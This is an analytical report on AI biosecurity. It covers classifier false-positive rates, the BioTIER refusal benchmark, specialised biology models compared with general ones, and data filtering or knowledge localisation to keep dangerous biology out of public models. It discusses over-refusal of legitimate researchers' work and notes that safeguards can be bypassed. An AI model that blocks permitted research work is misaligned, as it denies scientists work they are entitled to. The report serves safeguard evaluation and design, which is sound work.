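With the original classifier, only about one block in 2,100 stops a malicious request. The revision improves this to about one in 320. Wrong blocks outnumber correct ones because malicious requests are so rare, and no realistic improvement would reverse that. A classifier that wrongly blocked only one harmless request in 10,000 would still block about 1,000 harmless requests while stopping 95 malicious ones.

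The developer could also reduce wrong blocks by making the classifier less sensitive. But if that lowered the share of malicious requests it caught from 95% to 90%, the number getting through would double from 5 to 10 in every 100. A wrong block may give a student a slightly worse answer from the fallback model, while a missed request might, in the worst case, contribute to an attack. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend its launch policy, which it knew would frustrate legitimate users.

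The total also doesn't show who receives the wrong blocks. If professional biologists send 200,000 of the 10 million requests and receive 20,000 of the 30,000 wrong blocks that remain after the revision, the model wrongly blocks one in ten of their requests. Everyone else receives the other 10,000, or about one in every 1,000 requests. A laboratory could therefore find the model too unreliable to build its work around, even if it seems nearly flawless to the public.

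Further training of the classifier would mostly help the public, because it can learn relatively easily to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about making a weapon. But no amount of training will enable it to distinguish a virologist's request from an identical one sent by an attacker. For that, the developer needs to know who the sender is, where they work and what project they are working on.

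This pushes developers towards a separate service for biologists. If the developer in the example vetted all the professional biologists and gave them looser safeguards, it could avoid up to 20,000 of the 30,000 wrong blocks. It could also keep the public classifier strict, because fewer of the remaining users would need the blocked material. But it would rely on vetting and monitoring to deal with any malicious user it had approved.

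The pressure may be greater than it appears from the developers' own error rates. Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier triggers on content the company did not mean to block. It means to block dual-use work on the public product, so it counts blocking such work by an honest virologist as correct. In the example above, the same block counts as an error. A developer could therefore report almost no false positives while its public model remained useless for drug development.

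None of this requires a separate set of weights, since Anthropic runs such a service on the same model as its public product.

### Measuring the refusal boundary

Outsiders can check where developers have set their refusal boundaries by sending the same requests to many models. SecureBio built the BioTIER (Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal) benchmark for this purpose. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval in three rounds of review. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* sorts the prompts into three sets according to who should get an answer.

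| Set | Prompts | What the prompts ask about | Public users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The highest-risk information | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge that someone could misuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | Answer | Answer |

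The middle set covers requests where the right response depends on the user, which are the kind developers created trusted access for. The top set marks a limit that SecureBio thinks should apply even to approved scientists. If developers adopted that limit, lifting the safeguards for biologists would allow more requests but still not all of them.

SecureBio tested 52 models dating from 2022 to 2026, from 10 major developers. They included small models such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, large ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and both open-weight and closed models.

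The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, and the most cautious refused almost 100%. Many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller. Even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered nearly all of the 144 harmless prompts, many answered all of them, and none answered fewer than 75%.

The models that refused the most dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. But most of the harmless prompts they refused were borderline, so these models were not blocking everything that mentioned biology. SecureBio concluded that developers could reduce both kinds of error by better defining the line between dangerous and benign knowledge. This fits Anthropic's experience in August, when it rewrote its rules in more detail and reported far fewer fallbacks.

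The results are less informative about how often models refuse working biologists' requests. BioTIER's harmless prompts are ones that anyone should be able to ask, so a model can answer all of them and still refuse everything a virologist needs for work. SecureBio has not yet added tests for jailbreaks or for prompts in languages other than English, so for now a high score shows that a model refuses plainly worded requests, which are the easiest to detect.

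The combined refusal score would also be misleading for a restricted product. Suppose a model for approved scientists did exactly what SecureBio recommends, refusing all 249 of the highest-risk prompts and answering all 149 dual-use ones. It would refuse only 63% of the 398 prompts and look worse than a strict public model. A fair test of GPT-Rosalind or Mythos would have to score the two sets of prompts separately.

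BioTIER scores also changed from day to day, which SecureBio took as evidence that developers were modifying their models' safeguards. Some of the daily change may be chance, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt, but SecureBio also found larger changes over the three months it spent finishing the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts after Google began blocking requests at the programming interface, and it answered the harmless prompts as readily as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

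A refusal rate therefore describes a product on a particular date, so small differences between products are hard to interpret unless someone tested them at about the same time. An approved laboratory could also find that a request that worked last week no longer does. Refusals fixed in a separate model's weights would change only when the developer released a new version, so scientists could plan around them. But a developer that discovered a new kind of misuse could tighten a classifier within days, while retraining and retesting a model might take much longer.

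## The argument that specialised training makes a better biologist

The simplest reason to train a separate biology model is that it might be better at biology. Relaxing a general model's safeguards only gives scientists access to what the model already knows, whereas further training can teach it something new. For this to justify a second set of weights, three premises have to hold:

- Extra biology training improves performance on real research tasks.
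- The improvement is still worth having after the next general model comes out.
- A general model can't get the same improvement from scientific tools and databases.

OpenAI has published scores relevant to all three, and Anthropic has published laboratory results relevant to the last. Almost all of these figures come from the companies that sell the models.

### What the extra training added

Comparing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 is the cleanest test because OpenAI made the first by training the second further, so differences between them should come mainly from that training. OpenAI compared them on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the scores below are the percentage of tasks each model got right on its first attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text a model produces as it reasons and answers, so a model that uses fewer is usually faster and cheaper to run.

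| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Interpret chemical structures, predict a drug's potency and toxicity, improve a promising compound and plan its synthesis | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% fewer |
| GeneBench | Plan and carry out a long analysis of realistic genomic data, including quality checks and corrections | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% fewer |
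| LifeSciBench | Complete tasks drawn from practising scientists' work, from handling evidence to communicating results | 58.8% | 63.4% | 3.3% more |
| LabWorkBench | Work out how changes to a real laboratory protocol affect the result | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% fewer |

The specialist scored higher on all four benchmarks, but the gains are modest, from 1.2 percentage points in genomics to 7.4 in laboratory work. The system card gives no margins of error or task counts for them. If GeneBench had 200 tasks and each model tried each task once, two equally good models would differ by four points or more about a third of the time. The genomics gain could therefore be chance, but the training probably had some effect, because the specialist did better on all four.

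OpenAI designed these benchmarks itself and uses LifeSciBench to guide its work on Rosalind, so the model may have improved more on that test than in biology generally. LabWorkBench uses proprietary data, which should keep the answers out of the training material but prevents outsiders from checking the result. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse less, so some of the gain may come from tasks that GPT-5.5 declined to do. OpenAI did not publish refusal rates for these four tests.

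In genomics, the saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved about 6% more of the genomics tasks than GPT-5.5 and used 31% fewer tokens. Most of the 53.7% increase in "performance per token" that OpenAI's product page advertises for GeneBench therefore comes from using fewer tokens rather than solving more tasks. Dividing the June scores by the June token counts gives exactly that increase, and the same calculation reproduces the page's figures for the other three benchmarks. These figures describe version 5.5, although OpenAI has since released version 6.

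The evidence for the original GPT-Rosalind is similar but weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that the model scored 75.1% on BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, compared with 73.2% for GPT-5.4. It also beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which covers work such as searching the literature and designing protocols. Its base model is unknown, so the higher scores could come from biology training, a newer general model, or both.

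On balance, extra biology training probably does help. It helped most with laboratory work.

### Specialised training against a new generation

GPT-Rosalind-6 came out less than five months after GPT-Rosalind-5.5. According to Infobae's report on the launch, GPT-Rosalind-6 had no added biology training, so comparing the two versions means comparing a newer general model with an older specialist. The table shows the report's scores for both models in three areas, alongside the gains from specialised training.

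| Area | Specialised training: GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | New generation: GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 25.1% to 27.5% (up 2.4 points) | 28.9% to 49.6% (up 20.7 points) |
| Genomics | 20.4% to 21.6% (up 1.2 points) | 16.7% to 37.7% (up 21.0 points) |
| Tasks from practising scientists | 58.8% to 63.4% (up 4.6 points) | 44.0% to 61.3% (up 17.3 points) |

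On these figures, a laboratory with 1,000 medicinal-chemistry tasks would have got about 24 more of them right by switching from GPT-5.5 to the specialist model, and about another 207 right by then switching to version 6.

The two columns come from different test runs. On the tasks from practising scientists, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% in June but 44.0% in the later comparison. OpenAI used its largest reasoning budget so far for the later tests, which would normally raise the score, so it may have changed the tasks or the marking. The score changed about four times as much between the two runs as it had with specialised training.

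This makes it unsafe to compare scores across the two columns. For example, version 6's 61.3% does not mean that it is worse than version 5.5 was in June. The gains are safer to compare, provided that OpenAI tested both versions in the same way each time. If it gave only version 6 the larger reasoning budget, some of the later gain came from extra computing. But the differences in medicinal chemistry and genomics are so large that the extra computing would change the conclusion only if it accounted for most of the improvement.

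A defender of specialised training has two good replies. The first is that the general model may have improved partly because OpenAI trained it on the specialist's biology data. Biology training would then still matter, but a developer could do it in the general model without building a separate biology model.

The other reply is that a biology model trained from GPT-6 Astra might beat Astra, just as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5. This is plausible, since GPT-6 Cyber improved on Astra in its own field. The specialist's lead would then be temporary, but a developer could renew it with another round of training and would have to decide whether a few points are worth that.

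The evidence also has a gap in laboratory work, where specialised training did best. The contents list of OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 has entries for medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life-sciences research, but none for LabWorkBench. The new general model may have overtaken the old specialist at laboratory work too, but neither the contents list nor Infobae's report gives a score for it.

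### A general model that designs proteins

Protein design is a harder test for general models because scientists already have good specialised tools for it. The protein-design results OpenAI announced in November 2026 come from a preprint, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed.

For the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a minibinder, a small protein that attaches to another, should bind. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 then wrote code to generate the minibinders' shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's research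 partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

More than half of those successes (18) were against a single target, and another target had only one. OpenAI acknowledged that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported higher success rates, but noted that these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and how they define binding. The 10.9% also depends on both shape and sequence, because a good shape with a bad sequence would have failed. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, pointed out that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, so binding is only an early step towards a drug.

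GPT-6.2 did more of the work in another experiment. It was given the shapes of minibinders and proposed new sequences for them. Onava tested 296 proteins, and 123 bound. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) reported that 38 of the 123 shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original. OpenAI also used some unpublished structures, and argued that memorised training data could not fully explain the results.

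OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. Infobae reported the results for the two design tasks below, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reported the results for small-molecule binding and complete structures.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
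| Design a protein with a specified overall shape | 18.9% (internal research model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predict how a small molecule binds to a protein | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a complete structure from its sequence | TM-score of 0.38 (internal research model) | TM-score of 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models did as well or better on three of the four. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so beating it doesn't show that they can beat the best specialised model available. The internal research model has not been released, and GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's in computer tests.

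In the last row, OpenAI's best model clearly loses to ESMFold2. A TM-score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one. A program lays one structure over the other and gives each amino acid a value close to 1 if its predicted position is nearly right, falling towards 0 as the error grows. The TM-score is the average of these values, adjusted for the protein's length. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.5 means the prediction has roughly the right overall fold. OpenAI's best model scores 0.38, so it usually doesn't get the fold even roughly right, while ESMFold2's predictions are close to a perfect match.

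ESMFold2 belongs to a family of open-source protein models from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026), these models use evolutionary data, and ESMFold2 has generated binders that worked in the laboratory against five disease targets. General models are improving at structure prediction (0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model), but a scientist who needs a reliable structure today should use a specialised tool.

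Sceptics question what the successes mean. OpenAI has not disclosed the biology data it used to train the models, according to a *Nature* report relayed by HeadTopics, so it is hard to tell whether they are applying principles to new problems or recalling proteins they have seen. The low similarity of some successful sequences counts against simple copying, but it doesn't establish how much the models learned from related proteins or whether OpenAI trained them heavily on protein data. If OpenAI did, the preprint is evidence that a general model can absorb specialised training, and weaker evidence that such training is unnecessary.

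OpenAI isn't the only company whose general models have this ability. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, also relaying *Nature*, reported that Xinming Tu of the company Phylo had tested how well language models predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised models trained on large sets of protein sequences. Using obscure proteins makes it less likely that the models recalled the sequences, but doesn't rule it out. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that general models could identify functional regions of proteins from sequence alone, but did not compare them with specialised methods.

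### Giving a general model better tools

A general model can operate a specialised tool, so a scientist can use both. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell workspaces built on this idea.

Rosalind Workbench connects OpenAI's models to scientific software and data. A researcher can load DNA sequencing files, approve the model's plan for analysing them, follow the run and check the output's quality. The model can also compare protein sequences and structures, search the literature and suggest follow-up experiments. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* describes an October plan that offers eligible academic laboratories GPT-Rosalind and the Workbench together.

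Much of this does not require GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI's life-sciences plugins also work with its general models. The first plugin, released in April, connects to more than 50 public databases and tools, including AlphaFold, according to The Decoder. In June, OpenAI opened that plugin and a second one to all users of Codex, its software for carrying out long computing tasks with a model. Neither the June announcement nor the current product page compares GPT-Rosalind with a general model using the same plugins, which would be the most direct way to show what the specialised weights add.

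GeneBench comes closest to a biologist's work because it tests models as agents that carry out a whole analysis. Specialised training improved accuracy less on GeneBench than on the other benchmarks, but saved more tokens. This suggests that when a model can run an analysis and correct it, specialised training may improve its speed more than its answers, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

Anthropic's Claude Science is a similar workspace for general models. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which two general models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed minibinders against 15 targets. Claude chose the binding site on each target, ran publicly available specialised models to generate structures and sequences, refined the results and selected the final candidates. Staff approved access requests and kept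 the systems running but gave no scientific guidance after the initial instructions.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. When the models worked on many targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, as did 22.6% of Opus 4.8's. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic says the typical rate is 10% to 15%.

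The models also had resources that many laboratories lack. Each multi-target session could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic supplied a protein-design prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Anthropic took the typical success rate from a public collection of earlier designs, and did not have human experts work on the same targets with the same tools and computing power. So the experiment shows that a general model can run a successful design campaign, but not how much of the success came from Claude.

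Opus 4.8 was the weaker model overall, yet it came within about four points of Mythos Preview and succeeded against one difficult target that Mythos Preview failed on. The gap would likely be larger if most of the skill were in the language model's weights. Much of the performance probably came from the specialised tools, the computing power and the instructions.

These success rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 10.9%, because GPT-6.2 generated the shapes itself, while Claude could use specialised models for that step, and the two teams used different targets, filters and tests. Even so, given these rates, for now a laboratory that wants working proteins would give a general model the best tools available, and having the model do everything alone is mainly of scientific interest.

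More computing power can also partly substitute for specialised training. In OpenAI's risk evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro beat the specialist on four of six tests with roughly ten times the inference budget.

### Where specialised training still helps

Specialised training is clearly worthwhile for predicting complete protein structures. It also remains useful for turning a designed shape into a sequence and for filtering candidates before laboratory tests, since OpenAI relied on specialised models for both. UA.News reported that OpenAI's Joy Jiao called the protein-design work a proof of feasibility and said that key stages still need specialised systems. In Kasanmascheff's article, Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, similarly expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks.

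But these specialised systems are biological design tools that a general model can call, so their success is not a reason to retrain a whole language model on biology.

Some researchers are trying to combine biology models with general ones. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a single model trained on text and protein sequences together. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the general language model Qwen to work with a structure-prediction component. The protein training lowered its score on a 350-question subset of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers.

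A loss like that would be a good reason to put heavy biology training in a separate model rather than in one that everyone uses. But it isn't inevitable, because OpenAI judged GPT-Rosalind-5.5 comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology. Its training was probably much closer to what the model already did than predicting protein structures was to what Qwen already did.

A narrow model can also be valuable without being the best at everything. OpenAI earlier built GPT-4b micro, a small version of its general model GPT-4o specialised for protein engineering, and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times the level of stem-cell markers that the natural ones did. This comparison with natural proteins doesn't show whether a general model could have done as well.

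Laboratory work is the most promising case for a separate language model. A database can supply a protein's structure, but it seldom records why an experiment failed in a particular laboratory, and much of that knowledge is unpublished. A developer with private experimental records could teach a model things that public databases and the next general model would lack. The 7.4-point gain on LabWorkBench is consistent with this, though OpenAI has not said whether the training data included such records. The case for genomics is more modest and rests on cost. A company that runs thousands of similar analyses would benefit from using 31% fewer tokens even if the answers were no better.

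## The argument that dangerous knowledge can be kept out of the public model

A separate biology model might be worth training even if it were no better at biology than the general model, because it could let the developer make the general model safer. Refusals and classifiers limit what the public can learn about dangerous biology from a general model, but the knowledge stays in its weights, where someone who gets past the safeguards can reach it. A developer could instead leave the most dangerous material out of the public model's training data, so that nobody could extract it, and include it only in the training data of a separate model for approved scientists.

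Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the public model is the strongest safety argument for separate weights, because a variant that shares the public model's weights, such as Mythos, can't offer the same protection. The argument works only if a model's dangerous abilities come from training material that the developer can identify and leave out, the public model is still useful for ordinary biology and medicine without that material, and attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from research models much smaller than any on sale.

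### How filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Data filtering means removing documents from that collection before pretraining starts. It usually takes five steps:

1. The developer decides what counts as hazardous and gathers examples of hazardous and harmless documents.
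2. It uses the examples to build a filter, which may be a list of keywords, a classifier or both.
3. It runs the filter over the whole collection and removes the documents that the filter rates as hazardous.
4. It trains a model from scratch on what is left, usually with extra harmless documents to make up the numbers.
5. It compares this model with one trained in the same way on unfiltered text, using questions about both hazardous and harmless subjects.

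A stricter filter removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. The training data is also so large that a developer can't afford to run its best classifier on all of it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that, at Anthropic, a classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised hazardous test documents slightly better than a much smaller one but was too expensive to run on everything.

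The researchers also tried running the larger classifier after the smaller one. The model they trained on the resulting text answered dangerous questions slightly better than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspected that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real ones. A developer may not find out how good its filter is until it has paid to train a model on the filtered text.

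### What filtering removed

Chen and colleagues used only the smaller classifier to filter out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and gave them four-option multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%.

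At those rates, the unfiltered model would answer 337 of 1,000 such questions correctly and the filtered model 308, compared with 250 by guessing. Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or computer code, though their results for mathematics were noisier. But the unfiltered model was only slightly better than guessing, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove.

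A larger public experiment came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 keywords, which was about 8% of the main collection. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document. In others, a classifier checked them and put the apparently harmless ones back.

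Two tests measured the models' knowledge of biology related to biological threats. The first was ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each possible answer separately, which made it harder to pick the right one by comparing them. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
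|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Keywords only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Keywords, plus a classifier in the final stage of pretraining | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filters removed 40% to 50% of the model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice test, and almost all of it when the model rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can use general tricks to do well on multiple-choice questions, so the second test may better measure their knowledge.

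The general scores hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The two studies support the first premise as it applies to factual knowledge. If a developer removes the documents that contain a body of knowledge from the training data, a small model learns much less of it. But neither study tested whether a model could plan a project or work out why an experiment had failed, and both used models far weaker than the ones developers now worry about.

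### Why GPT-5.5 is a difficulty

OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and its specialist biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High in biology. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no specific training in virology, but according to OpenAI it at least matched GPT-5.5 on every biological-risk test except one on virology troubleshooting. Leaving virology out of the extra training could not remove what GPT-5.5 had already learned.

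A developer that wants to use this argument therefore has to filter the general model's data before pretraining. The argument does not apply to OpenAI's arrangement in June, because the widely available model already had the capability that was supposed to be kept from the public.

How much this counts against filtering depends on what OpenAI left out of GPT-5.5's training data, which it has not made clear. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, saw hints that OpenAI had also filtered some of the data for GPT-4o, an earlier general model, but she called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

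GPT-5.5's High rating is evidence about whether filtering works only if OpenAI filtered the model's training data. If it did, the model became dangerous anyway, perhaps because the filter missed too much or because the danger comes partly from material that no sensible filter would remove.

The last possibility is the most serious problem for the argument. Facts about a particular pathogen are likely to be in a fairly small number of documents, but the ability to diagnose a failed experiment probably draws on much of molecular biology and on general reasoning. A developer can't remove all of that and still have a good general model.

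However, filtering can reduce the risk without removing every dangerous ability. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, a model that raised the chance of success at every stage to 90% gave an overall chance of 59%. If filtering returned just one stage to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a general model that is competent at most of the work could still be much safer without a few specific pieces of knowledge, as long as attackers couldn't easily get them elsewhere.

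### What the public model loses

The public needs a model that can explain an infection, help with coursework or discuss a vaccine. In the Anthropic study, when the filter was too aggressive, the model first got worse at harmless chemistry and biology, but the researchers found a setting that caused no significant loss. O'Brien and colleagues also reported only minor effects on general capabilities.

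The second result is less reassuring for working scientists, because O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the threat-related test. The results suggest that a filtered model can still help students, but don't show that it can help virologists.

This loss may be acceptable for a developer with two models, since an approved virologist would use the other one. The scientists who lose most are those who need the missing material but can't get approval, or whose institution hasn't applied. A better classifier wouldn't help them, because the public model would not contain the answers.

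Filters also remove a lot of harmless material. In a test that included ordinary web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. The classifier is meant to restore the harmless documents, but it may also let some hazardous ones back in.

Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are harder to correct than mistakes in a safety classifier. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August without changing the model. A developer that had filtered out too much data would have to train the model further or wait for the next one.

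Makers of biological design tools have already accepted worse performance from leaving out data on viruses. The developers of Evo 2 left out the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, and the model performed much worse on those viruses as a result. ESM3, a protein model, also did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when trained without viral proteins.

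These examples are good evidence for the first premise, because leaving out the data clearly weakened the models where their developers intended. The drawback is that a scientist designing a vaccine against a human virus might want the missing ability. Sequence databases label their entries by organism, so excluding a group of viruses from a design tool's training data is easier than finding every relevant passage in a large collection of text.

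If SecureBio is right that models should refuse BioTIER's highest-risk questions even from verified researchers, a developer could leave the knowledge required to answer them out of every model it makes. The only reason to build a second model would then be to provide the dual-use knowledge that approved scientists need.

Even for that knowledge, a second set of weights may be unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use threat-related information when it was included with the question. They suggest that a company could keep such information in a database that its model can access only for trusted users. Public and approved users would then share one set of weights, without the dangerous knowledge built in.

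Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate database would probably work better for facts that scientists can look up than for skills that a model has to learn from many examples. The developer would also have to protect the database. But updating a database is much easier than retraining a model, and the developer could give each laboratory only the part it needs.

### One model with a removable part

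Training two frontier models from scratch, one with the dual-use material and one without, would be prohibitively expensive, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Researchers have therefore tried to get both versions from a single training run by confining knowledge of a subject to one part of the network and deleting that part from the public copy, an approach called knowledge localisation.

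Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a method called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the signal that tells the training program how to change each weight. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of each layer of the network for the subject they may want to remove, such as biology. They then treat the training text in three ways:

- When the text has a biology label, the whole network helps to predict it, but the program changes only the reserved weights.
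- With some of the text on other subjects, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may include biology that nobody has labelled, can change any of the weights.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero to produce a version of the model without knowledge of the subject. They can keep the complete version for people who need it.

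In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with two filters, one that removed only the biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They wanted their model to be bad at predicting biology text, and at any given level of general knowledge it was worse at this than either filtered model. It also kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter removed.

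The model needed about 5% or 6% more computing than an ordinary one to reach the same general performance. A developer might well accept that to get two versions of a model, though 5% of a frontier training run is a lot of money.

Localisation can do better than filtering because it copes with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With localisation, much of what the model learns from a missed document goes into the reserved weights, because they already handle similar text and so tend to change the most.

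Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then trying to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. In smaller models, more of the Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. If that trend continues, the method should become more effective as models grow, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

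*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that gives a model separate, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A hospital could have virology without cybersecurity, and a software company could have the reverse.

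In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Filtering took five times as much computing as modules to produce the five versions the researchers compared. Modules also coped better with missing labels. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well, so a lower score meant better removal. When only half of the training data was labelled, the score on a subject they had tried to remove was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering.

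Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which it can learn from other subjects. A score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that the model retained 60% of the dangerous knowledge, and a developer can't use the score to judge whether the model is safe. The gap between the model with a module and the model without it widened as the researchers increased its size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but frontier models are much larger than that.

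This is a third design, between a separate biology model and a general model with removable safeguards. The developer trains one model, but the public copy lacks some of the weights that approved users get. If it worked at full scale, it would give the developer the main safety benefit of a separate biology model without a second training run.

Anthropic has not used the modules in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has shown how well the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely connected to useful knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them.

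A developer that wants a separate model can now take a simpler approach: pretrain a general model without the dual-use material, sell that model to the public, and train a copy further on the missing material for approved scientists. Roland and colleagues tried this and got results similar to those from filtering and from modules, without pretraining each version from scratch. But the developer would have to run two models, and Shilov and colleagues point to evidence that a model may learn a subject less well when the subject is added after pretraining.

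This two-step approach, which first removes knowledge from the general model and then returns it to a copy, best fits the separate biology model that the safety argument requires. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also started as a copy of a general model, but OpenAI did not present it as a way to return knowledge that it had removed from GPT-5.5.

### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

Even if a developer removes dangerous knowledge from its public model, people might not be much safer, because an attacker could use another company's model. The main reason to doubt the third premise is RAND's finding that some open-weight models rival frontier ones and that people can cheaply remove their safeguards. If one of those models already contains the knowledge, removing it from ChatGPT or Claude would mostly lead attackers to use that model instead.

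It is hard to know how many open-weight models are dangerous, because developers seldom test them in ways that account for the particular risks of publishing a model's weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's proposed standards for such testing, and most met none.

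The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous. Some may be too weak to help anyone make a weapon, and others may have been trained on filtered data. But a company deciding whether to filter its own model can't learn much from those evaluations about what an attacker could get for free.

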